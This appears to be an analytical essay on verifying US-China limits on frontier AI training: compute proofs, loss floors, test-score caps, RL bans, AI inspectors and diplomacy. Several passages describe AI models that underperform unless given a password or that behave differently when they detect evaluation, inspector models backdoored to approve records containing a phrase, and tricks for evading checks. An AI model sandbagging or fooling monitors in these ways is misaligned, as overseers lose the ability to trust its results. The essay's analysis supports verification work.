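A yes-or-no answer contains at most one bit of information, but *k* such answers can distinguish between 2*ᵏ* possibilities. Suppose a verifier may ask whether a run used more than any amount it names, and knows that the true figure lies between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. It asks first about 10²³, the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, then about the middle of the remaining range, and so on. Six questions are enough to find the figure to within about 10 percent.

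Answers to different questions can also combine. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that a prover could make public claims about total FLOP, total tokens, or the absence of a training method such as reinforcement learning. Total FLOP alone leaves the size of the model uncertain. If the treaty also required a count of tokens, however, a rival could simply divide:

3.8 × 10²⁵ / (6 × 1.57 × 10¹³) ≈ 4 × 10¹¹ weights.

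It would no longer have to guess the batch size. Outsiders can also compare commitments. If two runs have the same dataset hash, they used the same data, even if outsiders don't know what it was. Including a fresh secret random number in each commitment prevents this comparison.

Adding noise to the answers gives only temporary protection. If each answer is off by a random error of about 10 percent, the average of 100 independent answers to the same question is off by only about 1 percent. To prevent this averaging, the prover would have to choose the noise once and repeat the same noisy answer every time. Small errors in positioning a warhead could similarly reveal more information over many inspections.

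Random checks of records reveal much less. An honest prover passes nearly all of them whatever its models look like, so even thousands of passes reveal almost nothing beyond compliance. Treaty negotiators should therefore worry less about the number of routine checks than about the number of questions whose answers the verifier cannot predict.

### Refusals and exemptions

A prover that refuses a check to protect a secret also reveals information. Baker and colleagues note that the other side could presume a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, and that a treaty could make the refusal itself a breach of procedure.

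Suppose the verifier believes there is a 5 percent chance that the prover is cheating. It expects a cheater to refuse half of all requests and an honest prover to refuse 2 percent. After one refusal, the probability of cheating is

(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 57 percent.

If honest provers refused 20 percent of requests, the same refusal would raise the probability to only about 12 percent. This would give honest states more freedom to protect their secrets, but it would give cheaters the same freedom.

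A quota could make refusals uninformative. For example, each side might have to withdraw exactly five sampled records a year, without explanation. But a cheater could use those withdrawals to hide false records. If 1 percent of the records are false and the verifier samples 300, it will draw about three false ones on average. Because the cheater can withdraw up to five, the chance of detection falls from 95 percent to about 8 percent. The verifier would need to sample about 1,050 records to get back to 95 percent.

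A failed check can reveal sensitive information even when the prover is honest. With warheads, it may expose part of an image. With AI workloads, the main risk is the investigation that follows, because each stage would require the prover to disclose more. A verifier might provoke technical faults to gain access to records it could not otherwise see.

Exempting military work reveals how many chips it uses. If a country has 200,000 monitored chips and accounts for the use of 184,000, the other 16,000 are presumably doing military work. If that number jumped to 40,000, the rival would know that something had changed. The exemption also weakens the treaty, since 16,000 H100s could reach the limit in under two days. The verifier would need at least some evidence about the exempt chips, such as a secret total with a proof that no single run exceeded the limit.

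### What the remedies cost

Coarse thresholds are the simplest protection. The verifier learns that a run was below 10²⁴ FLOP but not by how much. It therefore cannot tell whether a prover is moving closer to the limit from one run to the next, or whether a run was so close that a small accounting error could turn a pass into a violation. A safety margin would help, but it would forbid some runs the treaty was meant to allow.

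A fixed list of questions prevents a verifier from narrowing down a secret value by testing one threshold after another. The records to check can still be chosen at random. But the verifier cannot ask a new question when something looks suspicious, and the list will become outdated as training methods change. Adding a question would require a new negotiation, and the request might reveal what the verifier suspects or how its own models work.

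Limiting the number of questions a verifier can ask makes sense for threshold questions but weakens random sampling. With 100 checks instead of 300, the verifier's chance of detecting a 1 percent violation rate falls from 95 percent to 63 percent. It would be better to set a separate limit for each kind of question.

Delay protects secrets that soon lose their value, such as the timing of a military exercise. It does little to protect an architecture that a developer will use for years. And if the verifier had to wait 90 days, a state could finish a forbidden model in two days and use it for three months before anyone checked. A treaty could reduce this risk by delaying detailed records while requiring an immediate proof of total compute.

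### Redactions at Anthropic

Secrecy already limits checks between parties that are trying to cooperate. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of its access, which included interviews with staff and internal figures on pre-training, reinforcement learning and training compute.

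In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. But METR also reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other AI developers. Some of the redacted material was hard even to describe without revealing it.

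The agreement did let METR disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether important findings depended on what it removed, so readers know how much they have to take on trust. A treaty could copy this rule without giving up much secrecy.

METR's staff acted much like an information barrier, since they saw secret evidence and released agreed conclusions. But their evidence was less clear-cut than the mass of a piece of plutonium. METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, which makes it harder for outsiders to accept a conclusion without seeing the evidence behind it.

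A related dispute shows that reporting only that a value is below a threshold can hide how close it is. In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of that document put the central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models in question were low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

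Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, then asked for the full assessment. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. In a reply with the same title, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that reasons not to publish something don't justify keeping it from a committee.

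Anthropic had chosen to give METR access, and it plans to give lasting access to outside evaluators from several organisations. Rival states would start with far less trust and with secrets that matter more to them. They would also need an evaluator that both accepted, or equipment that could do the same job.

### Which secrets does each technique protect?

The table assumes the equipment works as designed, the prover answers every question, and neither side uses any of the remedies above. "Private specification" refers to the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, including its network tap. The last column covers taps on a site's outside cables together with a sealed evaluation room that releases only an agreed answer.

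| Secret | Older proof systems | Proofs with a private specification | Chip attestation with a log | Outside taps and a sealed room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Protected | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Architecture | Exposed | Partly exposed: layers and approximate size | Partly exposed if the verifier reviews the model's code | Protected |
| Training method | Exposed in proofs of training | Partly exposed: cost per step and chip efficiency | Partly exposed if the verifier reviews the training code | Protected |
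| Training data | Protected | Protected, apart from agreed claims about it | Protected | Protected |
| Timing and type of work | Partly exposed: when proofs arrive | Exposed: start, end and pace of the run | Exposed: regular log entries | Partly exposed: traffic volume |
| Number and location of chips | Protected, but without full accounting | Partly exposed: the monitored site | Exposed: number of chips; location partly | Partly exposed: location and approximate capacity |

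## Does a proven compute limit mean limited capability?

Compute became the usual stand-in for capability because the two rose together for years. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) attributes much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 to a millionfold increase in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Inspectors can also count compute without testing the model. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an ideal treaty might require an approved argument that each system is safe, but they settled on training compute because AI safety is still too poorly understood for that.

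Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that new AI laws relied on the link between training compute and capability just as companies were turning to other ways of improving models, such as having a finished model reason at length before it answers.

### What a fixed ceiling permits

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That figure includes the later reinforcement learning stage, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capability. The revoked US order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have missed most of these models.

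Algorithmic progress means that better methods and data achieve the same result with fewer operations. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a run of *C* operations will in *t* years achieve what now takes

*C* × 6ᵗ

operations. After two years, a fixed limit admits models that would have taken 36 times the compute when the parties signed. For the draft treaty's 10²⁴ FLOP, that is 3.6 × 10²⁵, close to the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B. To hold capability constant, the parties would have to divide the limit by six every year.

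| Years after signing | Compute at signing that would match a 10²⁴ FLOP run | Limit that holds capability constant | Time for 16 H100s to reach that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 5 years |
| 1 | 6 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²³ | 10 months |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²² | 50 days |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 8 days |

The last column shows why a lower ceiling is harder to verify. The draft treaty allows up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, which is safe only while a forbidden run would take years on that many chips. If the parties lowered the limit, they would also have to shrink that allowance, which would be harder to enforce because satellites miss small clusters.

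The sixfold rate may be too high for training runs under a compute limit. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many innovations help little or even do harm at small scale, and help more as training compute grows. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, with the public methods and text datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found a 12-fold gain in efficiency from better data and a 3.7-fold gain from better models. If these gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, and training under a fixed limit would be only 3.5 times as efficient after two years. But the study left out unpublished methods and everything after pre-training, so a leading laboratory probably improves faster than that.

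Kaplan's disclosure doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering, because it concerns only most of the models. The strongest may have used more, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN. Nesov guesses that a model at the level of Claude Fable 5.0, which Anthropic released in June, would still take about 10²⁶ FLOP with the newest methods. That is 100 times the draft treaty's limit, a gap that sixfold yearly progress would close in about two years and seven months. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, says Kaplan also considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure fits that view. It rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You).

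A ceiling with scheduled reductions therefore looks useful for a few years. But the parties would have to agree on the rate of reduction, and the best evidence about that rate is in each side's secret methods. A side that was improving faster than the agreed rate would have a strong incentive to hide it.

### No specimen of a dangerous model

Inspectors can compare a warhead with another that both sides accept as genuine, but there is no agreed reference example of a dangerous AI system. Developers instead describe dangerous capabilities in words. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of helping people with basic technical training to create and deploy biological or nuclear weapons. To test for this, evaluators might have novices simulate the steps of an attack, with and without the model, and measure how much the model raises their success rate.

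Even an agreed reference model would be less useful than a reference warhead. Two warheads with the same materials in the same arrangement work in the same way. But two language models with entirely different weights can do the same work, and a little extra training can change what a model does while barely changing its weights. A verifier would therefore have to compare behaviour. The comparison could use an openly published model, since both sides could run it, and the prover would show that its secret model scores no higher on an agreed test.

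Such a proof runs into a problem of logic. A high score on fresh, difficult questions shows that a model has an ability, but a low score shows only that the model failed under the conditions of the test. For a model *M* and one method *p* of prompting it, an evaluation can prove that

score(*M*, *p*) ≤ *s*.

The treaty requires this to be true for every *p*, including every prompt, every tool and every short course of further training, and nobody can try them all. The problem arises under a cap because developers then have a reason to make the model look bad, which they don't have when they prove its quality to a customer.

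### A floor under the training loss

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a limit based partly on how well a model predicts text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on common limits and not cross them until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough. The main measure would be pre-training loss,

−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ,

where *N* is the number of tokens in a text the model has not seen, and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69. Better models have lower losses, so the limit is a floor.

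Unlike a FLOP limit, a loss floor also accounts for better methods, which lower the loss even when compute stays the same. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models on a test set from its own code fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. At the recent pace, OpenAI would cross that range in about seven weeks, so even a small distortion of the loss figure would matter.

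The prover could use a system like *zkLLMPoT* to show in zero knowledge that the loss was above the floor, meaning that the committed weights, run as declared, predict the verifier's texts no better than the treaty allows.

Kaplan objects that a developer could easily worsen a model's measured loss without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Such a model gives Z a probability of zero, which makes its loss infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

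A less obvious trick would take a few lines of code. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.65. The developer multiplies all its probabilities by 0.95 and gives the remaining 5 percent to a meaningless extra token. The loss rises by −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.05, to 0.70, which hides about four months of progress at OpenAI's recent pace. The model still ranks the real tokens in the same order, and the developer can remove the extra token for its own use. An auditor who read the code would notice the change at once, but a verifier who received only a valid proof would not.

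Larsen and colleagues therefore want technical auditors to read the training methods and data, and perhaps to train the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities. Between rival states, such an audit would expose the secrets the proof was meant to protect, unless it took place in a sealed evaluation room.

Developers also split text into tokens differently. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. If two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, with a total loss of 175, the one that splits it into 250 tokens has a loss of 0.70 per token and the one that splits it into 350 has a loss of 0.50. Dividing by characters instead gives both a loss of 0.175 per character. This is easy to fix, but the parties would have to do so before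 setting a numerical limit.

Kaplan also objects that the loss does not capture reinforcement learning at all. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds o3, which scored 149 with roughly the same loss as GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a floor on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that pre-training differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later.

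Kaplan's third objection is that a floor might push developers towards reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers that stage more likely to produce models that act against human intentions, and says faulty training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Larsen and colleagues think existing pre-trained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning and similar methods to turn them into superhuman AI researchers.

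They still favour a floor as part of a wider agreement, but they worry about advances that developers discover and are not allowed to use. If the agreement collapsed, a company could apply all of these advances at once, and someone who stole them could do so even before then. The same could happen under a compute ceiling.

A rival learns from a pass only that the model is on the permitted side of the floor, but would learn much more from the loss itself. Pachocki admits that publishing OpenAI's figures gives competitors a clearer picture of its position. Laboratories used to guard their loss curves because the curves reflect the quality of their data, architecture and algorithms, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A rival that knew both the loss and the compute counter's reading could work out how much a developer gets from each operation.

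### A cap on test scores

Kaplan would also track the overall capability of the finished model. A treaty could turn this into a cap on test scores. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the evaluation in a TEE that accepts only code both sides have approved, and checking that the weights match those in use. The verifier would keep its questions secret.

A valid proof would establish that these weights, with this prompt, scored below the cap on these questions. But a developer could train a model to answer badly unless the prompt contains a password. If the password is ten random tokens from a vocabulary of 200,000, there are about 10⁵³ possibilities, so no tester would find it by guessing. A model might also underperform even if its developer didn't intend it to. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when they are being evaluated, and a model that can distinguish a test from real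 use can behave differently in each. The proof would still be valid in these cases because it covers only the computation that took place.

Tests also go out of date. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020 on MMLU, a widely used test on which random guessing scores 25 percent, and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023. Scores then levelled off because errors in about 6.5 percent of the questions put the practical maximum near 93 percent, so a cap of 92 percent would have restrained almost no one. The parties would need new tests every few years. Open Philanthropy warned in 2025 that capability evaluations were not on track to fill their role in such rules.

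A score cap also reveals capability more directly than a FLOP limit does. If a state's model scores above the cap on a weapons-design test, a rival learns that the model can help design weapons. A score below the cap would reassure the rival if it reflected a real weakness, but it would be worthless if the model had underperformed, and the rival could not tell which had happened.

### Proving that there was no reinforcement learning

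A ban on reinforcement learning would address the main gap in a loss floor. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* observes that the best scores on a broad capability index began to rise about twice as fast when reasoning models appeared in 2024, and that progress in Anthropic's models accelerated by a similar factor in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning explains both changes.

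With the random checks that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose, a proof would be strong evidence that the recorded steps from the starting weights to the final ones were ordinary next-token prediction on the committed dataset. The verifier would also have to check that the model in use has those final weights, since the prover could later train it further with reinforcement learning.

A prover could evade the ban without a single false record. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to each of a million mathematics problems, a program marks them, and the developer adds the correct ones to the dataset as ordinary text. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each answer changes the weights in proportion to

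*R* × ∇ ln *p*(answer),

where *R* is the answer's score and ∇ ln *p*(answer) is the change that makes the answer more likely. If *R* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, only the correct answers have any effect, and the change is the same as in next-token prediction on those answers. A proof about the steps cannot distinguish the two. The prover would have to show where every text in the dataset came from, which is a claim about history rather than arithmetic.

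A complete ban could also make models less safe because, as Kaplan notes, developers use the same stage to teach them to be helpful, honest and harmless. From the proof, a rival would learn little about the model's strength but something about the training method.

### The share of compute spent on research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the research that makes models more capable. Companies would log every job on their chips and convert the hours on different chips into a common unit. AI classifiers and people would then separate capabilities research from other work. The company would publish each category's share of compute, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. In one illustration, capabilities research takes 66 percent of a company's compute without a limit and 20 percent with one.

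Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model that helps to estimate the effect. Software progress is proportional to

*L*^0.55 × *K*^0.45,

where *L* is research labour, by people or AI, and *K* is research compute. If labour stays the same, cutting *K* from 66 to 20 percent of the total reduces the pace of progress to about 58 percent of what it was. A sixfold yearly gain in efficiency would shrink to a little under threefold. The exponents are assumptions, but the calculation shows the attraction of this limit: it slows the progress that erodes a compute ceiling.

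The prover could commit to the log and use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the jobs labelled as capabilities research make up at most 20 percent of the hours. The proof would not establish that the labels are right or that the log is complete. Dean and Larsen particularly worry about research done on outside chips or under the wrong label, and they think either could happen without deliberate deceit. They consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, but argue that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even when companies try to evade it.

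If this means 6 percent of all compute, a company that reported 20 percent might be using 26. By the same formula, its research would advance about 12 percent faster than agreed, which would probably be acceptable under a treaty. But 6 percent of a fleet of 200,000 H100s is 12,000 chips, and they would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in less than two and a half days. A limit on research compute therefore can't replace a check on large training runs.

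The published shares would reveal a company's priorities but not its methods. But the auditor would need access to code, datasets and transcripts to check the labels, and no state would willingly show those to a rival's inspectors.

### AI inspectors

An AI system could read these records instead. Scher and Thiergart suggest that one trusted by both sides might check complex properties without leaking anything else, although this would depend on favourable developments in the technology. In a sealed evaluation room, an inspection could work like this:

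1. Both sides agree on an AI model, its instructions and the answers it may give, and exchange hashes of all three.
2. The prover commits to its job log, code and data.
3. A random draw to which both sides contribute selects the records.
4. Each of the room's computer clusters runs the AI inspector on those records.
5. If the clusters agree, the room releases one answer, such as "the labels are correct", and erases everything else.

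The room can erase every trace of what the AI system read, whereas a human inspector would remember the secrets. A zero-knowledge proof of inference could in principle confirm that the answer came from the agreed model and the committed records.

Neither method shows that the answer is correct. Whoever trained the inspector could have taught it to approve any record that contained a certain phrase. Using several models from different makers would reduce this risk. The prover could also rehearse, since it would have a copy of the inspector. If each new wording of a false project description had an independent 1 percent chance of fooling the inspector, a prover who tried 300 wordings in private would have a

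1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent

chance of finding one that worked. The formula that favours the verifier in random sampling here favours the cheat. To make rehearsal harder, the parties could draw the inspector from a large pool after the prover had committed to its records, but a description that fools one model may well fool others.

Any inspector, human or artificial, will find it hard to judge the purpose of a job. A job that trains a model to find flaws in power station software uses the same operations whether the state wants to repair its own stations or attack someone else's. Dean and Larsen avoid part of this difficulty by counting any work that raises capability as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. An inspector then has to judge effects instead of intentions, but the effects of research are often unclear until it is finished. Dean and Larsen also admit that they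 have no crisp definition of capabilities research.

A matrix multiplication has one right answer, and the verifier can calculate the chance of missing an error. To measure an AI inspector's error rate, the parties would have to test it on cases whose right answers they both accepted, and the most realistic cases are secret. They could use old projects that they no longer mind disclosing, but methods change so quickly that good results on those might mean little. A state accused on the basis of the inspector's judgement could always dispute it, so the inspector would be more useful for choosing which records to examine closely than for deciding whether a state has broken the treaty.

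## Would the United States and China accept such checks?

Verification equipment is useful only if both governments let it in, and a state may refuse inspections even when it has nothing to hide. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes how Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the 1991 Gulf War. Its government believed the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never settled the world's doubts about Iraqi weapons, and those doubts contributed to the 2003 war.

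Coe and Vaynman argue that an arms control agreement needs monitoring that is likely enough to detect cheating but doesn't give the monitoring state too large a military advantage. These requirements conflict because an inspector who confirms that a base contains no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Where this transparency–security trade-off is severe, no amount of monitoring is both sufficient and safe.

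Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them. The most successful agreement of the period covered only the largest warships, which each side could count through espionage. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons they could monitor without each other's help. They agreed to inspections only in the rare cases where the trade-off between verification and secrecy looked mild. Satellites can find large data centres, much as spies could count warships, but satellite images can't show what the chips are computing.

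### The trade-off in numbers

In Coe and Vaynman's mathematical model, one state may secretly arm while the other watches. Leaving out a small discount for future gains, an agreement can hold only if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt succeeds within one period, τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and *k* is the cost of trying. *S* is what the two sides together save by avoiding conflict or an arms race. *G* is how much better off the cheater is after succeeding than after the agreement collapses.

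If λ = 0.1, *S* = 10, *G* = 50 and *k* = 1, in arbitrary units, the right-hand side is 4. If spies and satellites alone detect 10 percent of attempts, the left-hand side is 1.9, and the agreement fails. Inspections that raise the detection rate to 40 percent bring the left-hand side to 4.6, and the agreement holds. But if the inspections also improve the monitoring state's prospects in a conflict by 2, that state will want at least 2 more from the agreement, which leaves only 8 to reward the other side for complying. The left-hand side then falls to about 3.7, and the agreement fails again.

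Information barriers and zero-knowledge proofs reduce that last effect. If they cut the monitoring state's gain from 2 to 0.5, the left-hand side rises to about 4.4, and the agreement holds with the same chance of detection.

How much information barriers and zero-knowledge proofs can limit what a rival learns from inspections depends on the kind of secret. Cryptography protects weights and training methods well. But a state planning an attack mostly needs to know how many machines there are and where, and inspections still reveal much of that. An inspection of a small military site could even give a rival its first evidence that the site exists.

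In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies the same trade-off to AI and warns that better technology can make it worse. The more a verifier can infer from the same data, the less data the prover will want to hand over. Less data leaves more doubt about compliance, so the verifier asks for more access, which alarms the prover further. The prover must also consider what a rival could learn in ten years by analysing stored data with better AI. This is a much bigger worry for records of timing and traffic than for commitments, because a hash of data mixed with a secret random number should reveal nothing even to a very capable analyst.

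Daley's remedy is "filterability", meaning that the prover can check for itself what the equipment collected, kept and disclosed. The sealed evaluation room and the gateway with optical splitters are attempts to provide this. Daley thinks no one has yet shown that any system could provide it for frontier computing against a hostile state.

### What the two governments have agreed

So far, the United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, China announced an AI dialogue as a formal result of the leaders' summit in Beijing in May 2026, while the United States at first issued no matching statement. Chen (2026), in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, described the next round as the first official talks devoted entirely to AI since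 Donald Trump returned to office. The Jerusalem Post reported in *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks* that, before those talks, the United States suggested asking laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information.

*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng on 20 September, and that the two sides discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. It also mentions American accusations of AI theft and a general lack of trust.

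A few days later, Trump and Xi Jinping approved the dialogue and the alert channel at the White House. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the Americans call the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese call it AI. Both governments promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. Neither quoted passage mentions limits, inspections or verification.

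On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would also cover best practices for testing advanced models before release. He expected the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week to advance it. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports the speech and notes that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

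An alert channel relies on each side to report its own accidents, so it involves no verification. Shared testing methods could eventually help, since the parties to a treaty on capabilities would have to agree on tests. Such cooperation is difficult even between laboratories in one country. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models earlier in 2026.

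Verification addresses only one of two American objections to restraint. When asked whether the United States might pause frontier development, Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* treats this as a problem of assurance, which verification addresses. Verification does not address Trump's wish to stay ahead, because proof that China is complying does not compensate the United States for giving up a lead. Daley argues more generally that a leader who expects a lasting and decisive advantage has little reason to accept monitoring, while the state behind may welcome it.

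Daley therefore considers a weaker agreement, in which states would have to declare large training runs in advance but not limit them. A state would violate it by carrying out an undeclared run above the threshold. This agreement would require much the same counting of operations as a cap, but it would restrict states less. It also seems a more natural extension of an alert channel than a cap.

Chinese leaders have spoken more readily about common rules. At the World Economic Forum in 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against "reckless competition among countries" and offered to discuss rules under the United Nations, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*. According to China's account of the September summit, summarised in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), the two countries can jointly prevent the misuse of AI. *Safety of AI needs proof, not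 promises* (Dong, 2026) suggests using cryptography to prove facts about AI systems without revealing weights or data. Dong is an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, so the idea has at least some audience in China, but an academic's article doesn't commit the government to it.

The American government has shown some interest in nuclear inspections. In October, Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that the Trump administration was pushing for the United States and China to visit each other's nuclear sites. The Washington think tank IFP recommends using the AI dialogue to prepare verification measures and draw up joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities.

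### Whose chips?

Each government distrusts the other country's hardware. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chips, which the company denied building. The United States has barred new Huawei telecommunications equipment from its market since 2022 on national-security grounds, and is very unlikely to trust a Huawei chip to report accurately on a Chinese data centre. These suspicions make attestation particularly hard to negotiate, since each report depends on a chipmaker's root key.

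American export controls may add to the difficulty. Baker and colleagues note that the United States restricts sales of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries. The more China replaces American chips with its own, the less a verification system built into American chips could show about Chinese computing. Baker and colleagues suggest that verified limits on how buyers use exported chips might one day replace broad bans, which would give chipmakers more revenue. Both sides could find that attractive, but the functions that would reassure American officials, such as reporting a chip's location and workload, are close to what Chinese officials already suspect Nvidia of hiding in its products.

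Network taps and the sealed evaluation room avoid some of this problem, because neither requires the two sides to trust the same chip.

### Military work

The two governments have found it easiest to agree about nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Xi and then-President Joe Biden publicly agreed that AI should not control them. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, suggests that the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons may offer more room for agreement than other areas of either field. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed at the September summit to speed up work on military crisis communications.

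A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons can be useful without inspections, because each state has its own reasons to keep it. A promise to limit military AI in general has more need of inspections, because a state might gain an advantage by secretly breaking it. The two countries' meeting in Geneva in May 2024 focused on military uses of AI, but the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

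Harack and colleagues judge that states could verify rules on AI-enabled weapons only to a very limited degree today, and to a limited degree after five years of serious effort. Drones and other mobile devices are too numerous and too secret to check in detail. A compute limit could exclude weapons but still cover the data centres where armed forces train their models.

The two sides would then have to negotiate over exemptions. Cankaya thinks an agreement between the United States and China would need verification that can withstand determined cheating, especially if it contained no exemptions for the military. Negotiators may be tempted to exempt classified sites altogether, but such an exemption would have to be very small. If an exempt site must not be able to perform 10²⁴ operations within a year, it can hold at most

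10²⁴ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 79

The calculation assumes H100s running at the realistic speed used before. Those chips have enough memory for seven copies of Llama 3.1 405B, so a command centre could run a large model on them but not train one. The armed forces of either country would surely ask for more, and every additional exempt site would add to the total.

Harack and colleagues advise keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. A defence ministry could train its models in an ordinary monitored data centre, then move the finished weights to a closed base with few chips. Inspectors could check the training run without entering the base, although they would still need evidence that it held few chips. This looks more acceptable than opening every military computer room to inspectors, but the ministry would have to trust the monitoring equipment with some of its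 most valuable secrets.

### A joint paper from both countries

On 24 November 2026, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and European authors. The paper draws on past cooperation and discusses how to turn broad safety goals into concrete, checkable claims. It distinguishes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification and treats the three as complementary.

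The names suggest a division between checks by people, cryptographic evidence and equipment built into the computing system. For a claim such as "this run used at most 10²⁴ FLOP", inspectors could examine the training records and question the staff, a zero-knowledge proof could show that the committed records add up to no more than the limit, and network taps could confirm the number of steps. Each covers a weakness of another, since inspectors may be deceived or may spy, a proof does not cover an unrecorded run, and a tap may miss traffic inside a server.

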